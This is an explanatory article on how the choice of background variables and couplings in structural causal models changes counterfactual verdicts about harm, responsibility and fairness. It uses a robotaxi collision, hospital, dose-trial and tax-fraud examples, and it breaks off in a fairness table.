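# How the choice of background explanation changes counterfactual verdicts about AI responsibility

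## How a counterfactual verdict is computed

A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened if some past event had gone differently. When people say that an AI system treated an applicant unfairly, injured a patient or caused an accident, they usually mean that the outcome would have been different if the system, or the person's circumstances, had been different. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so analysts compute it from a model of how the actual outcome came about. The model needs assumptions about factors that nobody recorded, and two sets of assumptions can fit the same evidence but lead to opposite judgments.

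On the morning of 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), she had got out of a car in a queue and crossed quickly in front of it, behind a stopped SUV. The driverless car was doing 17 mph in a 25-mph school zone. She reported minor injuries. Waymo reported in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the car detected the girl as she emerged and braked to under 6 mph before contact, whereas a fully attentive human driver, by the company's model, would have hit her at about 14 mph. The 14 mph figure is a counterfactual, and Waymo's verdict was that the gap between the two speeds demonstrates the safety benefit of its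 system.

Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety, rejected the comparison. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, he argues that a careful and competent driver would have adjusted to the risks of a school drop-off before any child came into view. NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, is similarly investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). Video of what the car and the girl did cannot show what a different driver would have done.

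Three kinds of verdict depend on comparisons like this one: fairness, harm and responsibility. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defines a decision about a person as fair if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group. A harm verdict is a judgment that an action left someone worse off than they would have been under some alternative. A responsibility verdict is a judgment that a system's or a person's conduct brought about an outcome, typically because the outcome would not have happened without it.

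### The model

The standard tool for computing counterfactuals is the structural causal model, which comes from the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines it as having four parts: a set of observed variables; a set of background variables, whose values come from factors outside the model; a function for each observed variable that computes its value from its direct causes and some of the background variables; and a probability distribution over the background variables.

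Take an invented example, simple enough for mental arithmetic. Software in an emergency department decides how long each patient waits. Let X be the wait in hours and Y the number of days the patient then spends in hospital, with

Y = 2X + U.

X and Y are the observed variables. U is a background variable that stands for everything else that lengthens or shortens a stay: how ill the patient is, her age, luck. Suppose that U is −1, 0 or 1, each with probability one third, and that the software's choice of X has nothing to do with U. (Strictly, X has an equation too, with a background variable of its own.)

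The causal graph shows which variables depend on which others. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) derives it from the equations by drawing an arrow from one variable to another whenever the first appears in the equation for the second. Here one arrow runs from X to Y and another from U to Y. The graph contains less information than the equations. For example, Y = 2X + U and Y = X² − 5U have the same graph, though they describe very different hospitals.

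An intervention is a change that someone makes from outside, and we model it by replacing one equation. To make every patient wait an hour, we replace the software's rule for X with X = 1 and leave the other equations unchanged. This assumes that patients respond to an imposed wait just as they respond to one that the software chose.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, which Bareinboim and colleagues gloss as seeing, doing and imagining. In the hospital they look like this.

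| Question | Notation | Example | What can answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observational | P(Y \| X = 3) | How long do patients who waited three hours stay? | Ordinary records |
| Interventional | P(Y \| do(X = 3)) | How long would patients stay if the hospital made everyone wait three hours? | A randomised experiment, or records plus assumptions about the graph |
| Counterfactual | P(Y under X = 1 \| X = 3, Y = 7) | This patient waited three hours and stayed seven days. How long would she have stayed after a one-hour wait? | In general, only data plus assumptions about the background variables |

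The distribution in the middle row is the interventional distribution, which describes how outcomes would be spread across a population if someone set a variable to a given value for everybody.

It is easy to slide from the interventional question to the counterfactual one, since both contain the word "would". Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, separate them with an example that they take from an earlier textbook. Someone offers you $10,000 for correctly predicting a coin flip. You guess heads and lose. Across many flips, guessing heads and guessing tails win equally often, so the interventional effect of choosing one over the other is zero. But you lost, so the coin came up tails, and on this flip guessing tails would have been worth $10,000. Both answers are correct. The zero is what you need before the next flip; the $10,000 concerns the flip that has already happened.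 (Even the $10,000 rests on an assumption, if a very safe one: that the coin would have landed the same way whatever you had said.)

Even a good experiment cannot answer the counterfactual question by itself, because each participant ends up in only one arm. A trial that assigns waits at random shows how long some people stay after one hour and how long others stay after three. It never shows the same person on the same occasion after both waits. As Wang and colleagues note, the dependence between a person's two possible outcomes cannot be recovered even from randomised trials. Adding participants does not help, since only one outcome is observed for each of them. Extra assumptions, such as that a longer wait never shortens anyone's stay, can fill in the missing information, but the answer then depends partly on those assumptions.

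Some statisticians think causal analysis should avoid counterfactuals altogether. Philip Dawid, in a 2000 paper, called such counterfactuals "metaphysical" and wanted causal analysis to stop at interventions. De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, accepts that most counterfactual statements cannot be tested empirically, but still thinks it necessary to model them because the definitions of harm, credit and individual fairness use them. He adds that French law recognises fairness only at the level of the individual. Dawid's advice seems right for a hospital deciding whether to buy the software, since it needs to know what happens to patients on average, but it is of little use to the patient who waited three hours and wants to know how the wait affected her.

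### Abduction, action, prediction

With a full structural causal model, the counterfactual can be computed by a fixed three-step procedure, which Kusner and colleagues set out. The patient who waited three hours and stayed seven days can illustrate the steps.

1. **Abduction.** Infer the background variables from what happened. With X = 3 and Y = 7, the equation reads 7 = 6 + U, so U = 1. Apart from the wait, this patient was somebody who needed an extra day.
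2. **Action.** Replace the equation for the cause with the value of interest. Here that means setting X = 1.
3. **Prediction.** Solve the altered equations with the inferred background value left in place. Y = 2 × 1 + 1 = 3.

On this model, she would have stayed three days if she had waited one hour, so the two extra hours of waiting added four days to her stay. If everyone waited one hour, the average stay would be two days, because U averages zero. Her stay would be one day longer than that average because her own value of U, recovered by abduction, is one day.

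The evidence usually isn't enough to determine U exactly, so abduction gives a probability for each possible value. Suppose we know from the record only that she stayed "six days or more". Given her three-hour wait, this rules out U = −1 and leaves 0 and 1 equally likely. Carrying both values through the remaining steps gives an answer of two days or three, each with probability one half. This is ordinary Bayesian updating, with the model's distribution of U as the prior and the facts of the case as the evidence.

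The same steps apply to the crash in Santa Monica. Abduction would mean inferring how far ahead of the car the girl was when she came into view and how fast she was moving. Action would replace the software's response with a human driver's, and prediction would give the speed at impact. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the regulator, urges Waymo to release its video, including footage of what the child was doing before she emerged. She is in effect asking for better evidence for the abduction step.

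A background explanation of the outcome consists of the inferred background values and the equations through which they act. In the hospital example, each hour of waiting adds two days, and something about the patient adds one more. The prediction of three days is only as reliable as this explanation.

### Where the modeller chooses

The analyst has discretion over three parts of the model: the background variables and how they enter the equations; the graph, including any hidden common causes; and the choice of variables and of a baseline, the alternative against which to compare what happened. Once the model is complete, the verdict follows by arithmetic.

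Suppose Y = 2X + U still holds for waits of two hours or more, but the background variable U has the opposite effect for shorter waits, so that Y = 2X − U. Since U is as likely to be 1 as −1, every experiment on waiting times would give the same results as before. After a one-hour wait, a third of patients would still stay one day, a third two and a third three. Abduction still gives U = 1 for our patient, but prediction now gives 2 − 1 = 1 day instead of three. Loftus and colleagues make the general point that, unless a structural equation contains only observed variables, nobody can test whether it is correct without making some other untestable assumption. De Lara calls the choice "arbitrary and unfalsifiable". Experiments on X and Y cannot falsify it, but "arbitrary" goes a little far, because a doctor might have good reasons to doubt that whatever lengthens a stay after a long wait would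 shorten it after a brief one. Those reasons would have to come from knowledge of the illness, since a larger trial of waiting times would not supply them.

The graph is more open to testing. Suppose that the software sends sicker patients in sooner. Severity then shortens the wait and lengthens the stay, and if the records omit it, it is a hidden common cause. Loftus and colleagues use a system of three linear equations to show how such a variable drives correlation and causation apart. With severity Z, and numbers chosen here for convenience, the system could be

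X = −Z + U₁ and Y = 2X + Z + U₂,

where Z, U₁ and U₂ are independent and vary equally. (Constants that keep the waits positive make no difference.) The true effect of an hour's wait is still two days. But an analyst who leaves out Z and fits a line to the records will find a slope of only 1.5, because the patients who waited longest were the healthier ones. He would tell our patient that the two extra hours cost her three days, when they cost her four. A trial that assigned waits at random would break the link between severity and waiting and expose the mistake. The test is not always available, since no one can randomly assign, say, an applicant's race.

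Choosing a model's variables involves value judgments. Loftus and colleagues discuss graduate admissions at Berkeley in the fall of 1973, when the university admitted about 44.3% of male applicants and 34.6% of female ones. Each department admitted men and women at roughly equal rates, but women applied more often to the most selective departments. Admissions look fair if we model the department as the applicant's own choice, but if we model that choice as steered by upbringing and social expectation, the outcome can still look unfair, even if no admissions officer did anything wrong. The two readings share the same admissions figures and differ partly on the factual question of how people come to choose a field and partly on the moral question of which influences an applicant should have to answer for.

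Waymo and Koopman disagree about the baseline. Waymo's comparison appears to use a model called NIEON, a hypothetical driver who is unimpaired and always has eyes on the conflict. As Koopman describes it, the model measures how well a driver reacts once the hazard is visible, but not whether the driver should already have slowed down. A rough calculation shows how much the approach speed matters. Under constant braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount over each metre. Waymo's hypothetical human brakes from 17 mph to 14, so the squared speed falls by 289 − 196 = 93. If that driver had approached at 10 mph (an illustrative figure, since Koopman gives none) and braked over the same distance, the squared speed would have fallen from 100 to 7, and the car would have hit the girl at about 2.6 mph. It might well not have hit her at all, since a slower car covers less ground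 before the driver brakes.

The robotaxi hit the girl less hard than an attentive driver at 17 mph would have, but probably harder than an equally attentive driver at 10 mph would have. This is a verdict flip, a reversal of the judgment when one defensible model replaces another, and it does not depend on any disagreement about physics or reaction times. Measuring how fast people drive past schools at drop-off time would help show which baseline is realistic, but it would not settle whether a driverless car should have to match the typical driver or the careful one.

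## Why the same evidence supports opposite counterfactuals

Settling the baseline would end the argument between Waymo and Koopman, but two analysts can agree on the baseline, the causal graph and every figure from a perfect experiment and still reach opposite conclusions about what would have happened to one person. The hospital example used a slightly contrived equation to produce such a disagreement, but it can arise even when the cause and effect each have only two possible values.

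### Four ways to respond

In a blog post, *Causal graphs and counterfactuals*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong described a case in which A is a cause of B and both are either 0 or 1. Whatever the value of A, B equals it with probability 3/4. On one occasion, both were 0. He asked what B would have been if A had been 1.

The interventional answer is "1, with probability 3/4", which ignores the fact that B was 0 on this occasion. We need a model of the background to use that fact.

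A response function specifies what one individual's outcome would be under each possible value of the cause. If the cause A and the outcome B are both binary, there are only four response functions: B copies A, B reverses A, B is always 0, or B is always 1. Pearl (2000), in *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference*, notes that background factors, whatever their number and kind, can only determine which of the four applies.

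Let p be the probability that B is always 0. In the evidence, B is 0 three quarters of the time when A is 0. Only "copy" and "always 0" produce that result, so "copy" has probability 3/4 − p. When A is 1, B is 1 three quarters of the time, through "copy" or "always 1", so "always 1" also has probability p. That leaves 1/4 − p for "reverse". Since no probability can be negative, p lies between 0 and 1/4.

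| Response function | B if A = 0 | B if A = 1 | Probability | With p = 0 | With p = 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 0 | 1 | 3/4 − p | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Reverse | 1 | 0 | 1/4 − p | 1/4 | 0 |
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | p | 0 | 1/4 |
| Always 1 | 1 | 1 | p | 0 | 1/4 |

Every value of p in that range predicts the same experimental results, so more trials would not help to find it. The counterfactual does depend on it. Seeing A = 0 and B = 0 rules out "reverse" and "always 1". Of the remaining probability of 3/4, "copy" has 3/4 − p, so the chance that B would have been 1 is

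(3/4 − p) ÷ 3/4 = 1 − 4p/3,

which runs from 2/3 when p is 1/4 up to 1 when p is 0. (This assumes that whatever set A to 0 had nothing to do with the response function, as in a randomised experiment.)

Armstrong remarks that one could physically build B either way. Consider two sealed boxes, each with a switch and a lamp. The reversing box copies the switch three quarters of the time and does the opposite otherwise. The coin-tossing box copies the switch half of the time and otherwise tosses a coin to decide whether to light the lamp. From outside, the boxes behave identically. If the switch is off and the lamp is dark, turning the switch on would certainly have lit the lamp in the reversing box, but the chance is only 2/3 in the coin-tossing box. The right answer depends on the mechanism, so someone could find it by opening the box, but not from a record of switches and lamps alone.

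The range gets wider as the average effect gets smaller. Suppose B equals A only half the time. "Copy" and "reverse" then have probability 1/2 − p each, and the two constant rules have p each, where p can be anything from 0 to 1/2. The chance that B would have been 1 becomes 1 − 2p, which ranges from 0 to 1.

Suppose hospital software randomly assigns patients to a north or a south ward, and half of the patients in each ward recover. Let p be the share of patients who would recover in either ward. If p is 1/2, the ward makes no difference to anyone, because the other half would recover in neither. If p is 0, the ward decides every outcome, because half of the patients would recover only in the north and half only in the south. The hospital's managers can conclude from the trial that the wards are equally good on average, but the family of a patient who did not recover in the south ward cannot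 tell from it whether she would certainly have recovered in the north ward or certainly not.

At the other extreme, if B equals A 99% of the time, the same calculation gives a chance of at least 98/99, so the choice of background explanation hardly matters for a nearly deterministic system.

### The limits in general

A coupling is a joint distribution over an individual's outcomes under different interventions. An experiment usually fixes only its margins, meaning how common the outcome is under each intervention separately, so different couplings can fit the same results.

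Let a be the probability of some outcome with the cause and b its probability without the cause. Let c be the probability that a person would have the outcome either way. Then c can be no larger than a and no larger than b. The people who would have the outcome in at least one of the two situations make up a + b − c of the population, which cannot exceed 1, so c is at least a + b − 1. Together,

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ c ≤ min(a, b).

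These are the Fréchet bounds. The share of the population that has the outcome only because of the cause is a − c, so it lies between max(0, a − b) and min(a, 1 − b).

For a person who was exposed to the cause and had the outcome, we divide by a to get the chance that the outcome would not have occurred without the cause, known as the probability of necessity. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derive these limits for data without confounding and prove that they are sharp, meaning that nobody can narrow them without further assumptions. Armstrong's range of 2/3 to 1 is an instance of a related formula for a person who had neither the cause nor the outcome.

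Suppose a randomised trial finds a complication in 15% of patients when software sets their drug doses and in 10% when doctors do. A patient in the software group has the complication. Of every 15 patients like her, at most 10 would also have had it if a doctor had set their doses, so at least 5 would not. The probability that the software made the difference is therefore at least 1/3 and could be as high as 1. If the standard of proof is "more likely than not", the trial is compatible with either verdict.

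If the software's complication rate were 25% instead, the lower limit would be 15/25, or 0.6, and the verdict would be the same under every coupling. Tian and Pearl report that courts have often required an exposure to at least double the risk before holding anyone responsible. They call the rule conservative because doubling the risk guarantees a probability of at least one half that the exposure made the difference. But a smaller increase, such as from 10% to 15%, doesn't show that the exposure probably made no difference.

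*Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) points out that recording more about each person can narrow the limits. In the example of the two wards, suppose a blood test divides the patients into two equal groups. In the healthier group 90% recover in either ward, and in the sicker group 10% do. Out of 100 patients sent to the south ward, 45 sicker patients and 5 healthier ones fail to recover. Only 5 of the 50 sicker patients would have recovered in the north ward, so it could have saved at most 5 of those 45, plus all 5 of the healthier ones. The chance that the north ward would have saved a patient who did not recover in the south is therefore at most 10/50, or 1/5, whereas without the blood test it could have been anything up to 1. If that patient is known to be in the healthier group, however, the range is still 0 to 1.

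### Better or worse at a higher dose

When outcomes lie on a continuous scale, rival couplings can disagree about whether a change would have helped or harmed a particular person. De Lara invents a trial that assigns patients random doses t between 0 and 10. Health scores at dose t are normally distributed with mean m(t) = 10 sin(πt/14) and standard deviation 1. The mean is about 7.82 at dose 4 and 9.75 at dose 6, so the higher dose raises the average score by about 1.93 points.

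A patient who scored 9 at dose 4 was 1.18 above the average for that dose and did better than about 88% of patients. If we assume rank preservation, she would do better than about 88% of patients at any dose. At dose 6, where the average is 9.75, she would then have scored 9.75 + 1.18, or about 10.9, so the higher dose would have helped her. If we instead assume that the ranks reverse, so that the best responders at dose 4 are the worst at dose 6, she would have scored 9.75 − 1.18, or about 8.6, and the higher dose would have harmed her.

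The two equations are

Y = m(T) + U and Y = m(T) + sign(5 − T) × U,

where T is the dose and sign(5 − T) is 1 for doses below 5 and −1 for doses above it. Since U has a normal distribution centred on zero, flipping its sign changes nothing that the trial could measure.

The two assumptions give opposite verdicts for only some patients. In De Lara's example, a patient named Alice scored 5 at dose 4. She would have scored about 6.9 at dose 6 under rank preservation and 12.6 under reversal, so the higher dose would have helped her on either assumption. Reversal implies harm only for the roughly one in six patients who scored above 8.78 at dose 4, the midpoint of the two means. The trial's average would not reveal this harm.

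Rank reversal could have a medical basis. If U is how much of the drug a patient's body absorbs, a strong absorber might do best on a low dose and be the first to suffer from a high one. If U is general robustness, a patient who does unusually well at one dose should also do well at another. Measuring drug levels in the blood would help decide between these explanations, because it would turn part of the background into an observed variable.

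De Lara also gives a model that lies between the two. It draws each patient's whole dose-response curve at random from a Gaussian process, a distribution over curves in which the scores at any set of doses are jointly normal. The curves average out to m(t) and have a standard deviation of 1 at every dose, as the trial requires. The correlation between one patient's scores at doses t and t′ is

exp(−|t − t′|² / (2σ²)), with σ = 2.

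(The paper prints this formula without its minus sign, which would make correlations larger than 1.) For doses 4 and 6 the correlation is e^(−1/2), or about 0.61. Our patient's expected score at dose 6 is then 9.75 + 0.61 × 1.18, or about 10.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.8. There is roughly a 3% chance that she would have done worse at the higher dose than the 9 she actually scored. Between doses 4 and 10 the correlation is about 0.01, so on this model her result at dose 4 barely helps predict how far she would have been from the average at dose 10.

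These models show how De Lara's canonical representations work. He replaces the noise term in a standard structural equation with a probability distribution over response functions, which here are whole dose-response curves. Judea Pearl and Alexander Balke used the same method in 1994 to calculate bounds, while De Lara uses it to build models. He divides each model into a part that data can test and a part that the analyst chooses.

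1. For each dose, find the increasing function that turns a standard normal score e into an outcome with the right distribution. In the example this function is m(t) + e. The trial determines it completely.
2. Choose how a patient's e varies from dose to dose. A constant e preserves ranks, a change of sign at dose 5 reverses them, and an e that drifts gradually gives the intermediate model.
3. Put the chosen e through the function for each dose to get the patient's outcomes.

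An analyst can replace the choice in step 2 without changing the fit to the data or re-estimating anything. Changing an ordinary equation, however, can alter the model's predictions. For example, doubling the effect of the dose in Y = m(T) + U would preserve the ranks but change predictions that a trial could refute. De Lara proves that, when there are no hidden common causes, every structural causal model has a canonical representation and every canonical representation corresponds to a structural causal model. Larger causal graphs rule out some couplings but generally leave many to choose from.

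### Assumptions that leave one answer

Analysts often still report a single counterfactual answer because their models contain an assumption that selects one coupling. The most familiar such assumption is additive noise. In Y = m(T) + U, an analyst fits the curve m and treats the residual U as the individual's own contribution. An analyst who carries that residual from one dose to another assumes rank preservation, perhaps without noticing. De Lara criticises papers that assume "without loss of generality" that the outcome increases with the noise. That phrase is accurate for predicting experiments, but in counterfactual work this assumption does most to determine the answer.

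For outcomes that either happen or don't, the usual assumption is monotonicity, which means the cause never prevents the outcome in anyone. This removes the "reverse" rule, so in Armstrong's case p must be 1/4, and the answer is 2/3. In the example of the two wards, p must be 1/2, so the choice of ward changed nobody's outcome. Tian and Pearl show that, under monotonicity and without confounding, the probability of necessity is always the lowest value consistent with the data. For the patient with the complication, that is 1/3. The assumption is often plausible, but in a lawsuit over the dosing software it would favour the defendant.

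Data can sometimes refute monotonicity. Suppose that 40% of people get a disease in ordinary life, when only some are exposed to a chemical, but that only 35% get it in an experiment that exposes everyone. If monotonicity held, exposure would never prevent the disease, so everyone who gets it in ordinary life would also get it when exposed, and the experimental figure would be at least 40%. Either the chemical protects some people or the experiment drew on a different population. As Tian and Pearl note, any figures that pass this check fit some monotonic model, but they may fit non-monotonic models too.

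On a continuous scale, knowing that the cause never hurts anyone is not enough to determine a single counterfactual answer. Even if every patient does better on dose 6 than on dose 4, two patients with nearly equal scores at dose 4 could swap ranks at dose 6 and both still gain. We also need an assumption about how the background variable affects the outcome.

Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman (2023), in *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned SCMs*, examine this problem for neural networks that learn structural equations from data. In their opening example, the cause T is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and U is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Two models agree that Y = U when T is 1. When T is 0, the shifting model has Y = U − 1 and the mirror model has Y = −U. Both models then spread Y evenly between −1 and 0, so no amount of data can distinguish them. Suppose we observe T = 0 and Y = −0.3.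 Under the shifting model, U must be 0.7, so Y would have been 0.7 if T had been 1. Under the mirror model, U must be 0.3, so Y would have been 0.3.

Both models are bijective, meaning that for a given value of T, each value of U corresponds to exactly one outcome and vice versa. Abduction therefore recovers U with certainty in both models, yet their counterfactuals still disagree. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman prove that a stronger condition removes the disagreement. The outcome must be a single number with a smooth, strictly increasing cumulative distribution, and the equation must be smooth and either strictly increasing in a single background variable for every value of the cause or strictly decreasing for every value. The rank of a person's U then determines the rank of their outcome among people with the same T. Since U stays the same in the counterfactual, so does the outcome's rank. The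 mirror model fails the condition because Y rises with U when T is 1 and falls when T is 0.

With two or more background variables, fitting the data provably cannot guarantee correct counterfactuals. For example, if U₁ and U₂ are independent standard normal variables, a plot of many draws of the pair forms a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation. A second model can use the true equation but, for some values of the cause only, rotate the pair before applying it. This model fits the data exactly as well as the true one, however much data there is. But the two models will generally give different answers to a counterfactual that moves from a value of the cause without the rotation to one with it.

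De Lara's trial can illustrate the result. Let the score at dose 4 be m(4) + U₁, and at dose 6 let it be

m(6) + U₁ cos θ + U₂ sin θ.

For every angle θ, the scores at dose 6 have the right mean and a standard deviation of 1. An angle of 0° preserves ranks, 180° reverses them, and 90° makes a patient's two scores unrelated. About 53° reproduces the intermediate model's correlation of 0.61. A network trained on the trial data could learn any of these angles and fit the data equally well.

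Chen and Du (2025), in *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability*, look for conditions under which all compatible models answer every counterfactual question alike. They show that models do so if they are exogenously isomorphic, which means that a one-to-one relabelling of each background variable turns the equations and probabilities of one model into those of the other. The relabelling must be the same for all values of the causes. In the hospital example with Y = 2X + U, measuring U in hours instead of days would leave every counterfactual unchanged. But no single relabelling produces the rival hospital model, in which U has the opposite effect after short waits, because U would have to become −U for short waits and stay the same for long ones.

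Chen and Du then give two sets of assumptions that guarantee an isomorphism. The first applies to bijective models and requires knowing the causal order, the distribution of the observed data and the counterfactual transport. The transport is a function that maps a person's outcome under one value of the cause to the same person's outcome under another. In the dose example, it is "add 1.93" under rank preservation and "subtract from 17.57" under reversal. Assuming the transport is very nearly the same as assuming the answer, and Chen and Du acknowledge that the assumption is hard to verify. The second set applies to triangular monotonic models. These allow several background variables, but the variables must enter in a fixed order and each must change its own part of the outcome in a consistent direction, which excludes the rotations. Several neural networks from earlier research meet these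 conditions.

Such theorems guarantee that everyone who accepts their assumptions gets the same answer. Whether that answer is true depends on whether the assumptions are true, and rank reversal fits De Lara's trial even though it violates most of them. The same caution applies to outcomes in unordered categories, for which researchers often use a coupling called Gumbel-max sampling.

### Measuring a counterfactual directly

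Experiments can measure some counterfactual quantities without any assumption about couplings. Raghavan and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data*, describe an auditor who suspects that a car's colour affects whether an AI system issues a speeding ticket from traffic footage. Giving drivers cars of random colours would not isolate this effect, because colour might also change how fast people drive, for instance if others on the road react to a red car. But the auditor can recolour the cars in the video, which changes the colour the system receives without changing the driver's actual car or speed.

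An auditor can edit footage of red cars so that the cars look blue, feed it to the system, and count the tickets. This measures a counterfactual, the share of red-car drivers who would have got a ticket if their cars had looked blue. Raghavan and Bareinboim call this procedure counterfactual randomisation.

They also prove that these experiments have a limit. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of red-car drivers get tickets, and that 20% would get them if the footage showed their cars as blue. A driver who got a ticket in a red car wants to know whether the colour was to blame. Of every 30 drivers in her position, at most 20 would also have got a ticket with the blue footage, so the probability that colour was to blame is at least 1/3 and may be as high as 1. Their theorem implies that even the full range of such experiments cannot reduce this to a single number without further assumptions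 about the equations, though the experiments can narrow the range more than ordinary trials can. The theorem applies when we can observe only one decision per driver. An auditor who could run the software on the red and blue versions of the same clip, with the same random draws, would see both decisions for this driver, whereas nobody can see both outcomes for a patient.

### Dawid's objection

All of this supports Dawid's complaint in *Causal Inference without Counterfactuals* (2000) that conclusions about counterfactuals may depend on assumptions nobody can check. In his reply, Pearl quotes a principle that Dawid calls Jeffreys's Law, which says that two models should lead to the same inferences if observation cannot distinguish them. The two boxes and the rival models of the dose trial both violate this principle. Dawid therefore advises researchers to reason about interventions but not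 counterfactuals.

Pearl replies that untestable assumptions do no harm when a counterfactual conclusion has no practical consequences, and that when it does have them, we can test it by seeing how decisions based on it turn out. He applies this to Dawid's example of someone whose headache goes away after taking an aspirin and who wonders whether the aspirin was the reason. Pearl reads the question as a prediction about the same person's future headaches. Researchers could follow people over many headaches and check whether those who recovered after one aspirin are more likely than average to benefit from the next. He compares this with Ohm's law, which lets us state what the voltage across a resistor would have been at another current, although nobody can pass two different currents through it at once.

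The comparison works because a resistor barely changes from one minute to the next, and Pearl grants that his test requires people not to change either. If a sealed box keeps the response function it received at the factory, flipping the switch a second time shows what would have happened the first time. If it draws a new response function at every use, even a thousand more flips show nothing about what would have happened then. Repeated trials can therefore uncover lasting traits, such as a person's sensitivity to aspirin, but not temporary circumstances, such as where a child was standing behind an SUV on a particular morning.

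The dilemma also seems to overlook some cases. If a court rules that a drug caused a woman's diabetes, the manufacturer has to pay her, but nothing that happens afterwards will show whether the ruling was correct.

The better reply to Dawid is De Lara's, that law and ethics need counterfactual judgments. Dawid and Musio describe a 2014 case in which more than three thousand women sued Pfizer, claiming that its cholesterol drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. The plaintiffs had to show both that Lipitor can cause diabetes and that it had caused theirs. The court held that they had not established the general claim for doses of 10, 20 and 40 mg, but it was open to considering that claim at 80 mg. In the two cases chosen for closer attention, it found that the plaintiffs could not establish the individual claim at any dose. A clinical trial could in principle settle the general claim. The individual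 claim is a counterfactual about one woman, so a court could never compensate anyone if it refused to consider counterfactuals.

Dawid accepts this. He and Musio hold that counterfactuals are unnecessary for predicting the effects of an action but needed for deciding what caused a past outcome. (According to Pearl, Dawid already regarded the second kind of question as valid and important in 2000.) Dawid and Musio add that the answers remain partly arbitrary, and that extra information about the case can reduce this arbitrariness but generally can't remove it. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) likewise concludes that in lawsuits, even the best possible data and some very strong conditions put only upper and lower limits on the probability of causation.

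Courts and patients have good reason to ask what would have happened, but needing an answer doesn't give them more evidence. If a sound trial showed that 80 mg of Lipitor more than doubles the risk of diabetes in women like the claimant, a court could find that the drug probably caused her illness without choosing a coupling. With a smaller increase, the finding would depend on which coupling the court or its expert witness assumed.

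## How fairness verdicts change with the model

When someone complains that software discriminated against them, the alleged cause is a protected attribute, such as race, sex or nationality, and the outcome is the software's decision. An auditor can usually run the software on any input to see what it would decide. Choosing the right input is harder, because nobody can observe the income, exam score or criminal record that the same person would have had as a member of another group.

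### What counterfactual fairness requires

In the definition that Kusner and colleagues give, A is the protected attribute, X stands for the person's other recorded attributes, U for the background variables and Ŷ for the software's prediction. The predictor is counterfactually fair if

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every prediction y, every combination of x and a, and every other value a′ that A could take. Both sides condition on the same facts about the same person. The subscript A←a′ means that we set A to a′ and let the change work through to every attribute that depends on A. The left side therefore describes the prediction this person gets, and the right side the one they would have got in the other group.

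Testing for counterfactual fairness is different from comparing two people with identical records. Suppose a test score is X = A + U, and two applicants both score 5, one with A = 1 and U = 4, the other with A = 0 and U = 5. A predictor that outputs U gives them different predictions, 4 and 5, yet it is counterfactually fair. If the first applicant had had A = 0, her score would have been 4, but her U would not have changed, so her prediction would still have been 4.

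The definition is also stricter than a test of averages, which would require only that the software approve as many people if everyone had A = a as if everyone had A = a′. Kusner and colleagues object that software could pass such a test while discriminating strongly against half the population and strongly in favour of the other half, much as the trial of the two hospital wards could hide large effects on individual patients.

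A predictor is guaranteed to be fair if it uses only attributes that A does not affect, directly or indirectly. Changing A then leaves the predictor's inputs unchanged, so its output stays the same. Establishing this requires knowing which attributes A affects, but not the equations, so the guarantee holds for any choice of coupling.

Race and sex affect most of what an employer or a bank records about a person, so Kusner and colleagues propose inferring the background variables and using those as inputs instead. They imagine an insurer who notices that owners of red cars have more accidents. Aggressive drivers like red cars, and so do members of a certain race, who drive no more aggressively than anyone else. Charging by colour alone would overcharge members of that race. If the liking for red is X = A + U, where A is race and U is aggressiveness, the insurer can subtract A from X and charge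 for U. This calculation requires the customer's race, so deleting race from the software's inputs would make it unfair. But the correction works only if the remainder would have been the same had the customer belonged to another race, which is an assumption about the background.

### Bob and his immigrant counterpart

Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, give an example inspired by the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, many of them with immigrant backgrounds. A tax authority predicts fraud from income, which runs from 0 to 1. Nationality N is 1 for locals and 0 for immigrants, and

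Income = 0.5 + 0.2N + U,

where U is normally distributed around zero. Bob is a local with an income of 0.9. Abduction gives U = 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2, so as an immigrant he would have earned 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. Suppose the classifier flags everyone who earns less than 0.5. It flags neither Bob nor his counterpart, so it treats Bob fairly.

Valério and colleagues note that the counterpart's income would change if the graph or the equations did. Suppose we reverse the sign of U for immigrants, a device De Lara used in his dose trial. Locals still earn 0.7 + U, but immigrants now earn 0.5 − U. As in that trial, no one could detect the reversal from records or experiments. Bob's U is still 0.2, but his counterpart now earns 0.3. The classifier would have flagged Bob if he had been an immigrant, so it treats him unfairly.

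The first model subtracts 0.2 from every local's income, and the second replaces an income of I with 1.2 − I. Here are the results for three locals.

| Local's income | Classifier's decision | Counterpart in the shifting model | Counterpart in the mirror model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Flags | 0.2, also flagged: fair | 0.8, not flagged: unfair |
| 0.6 | Does not flag | 0.4, flagged: unfair | 0.6, not flagged: fair |
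| 0.9 (Bob) | Does not flag | 0.7, not flagged: fair | 0.3, flagged: unfair |

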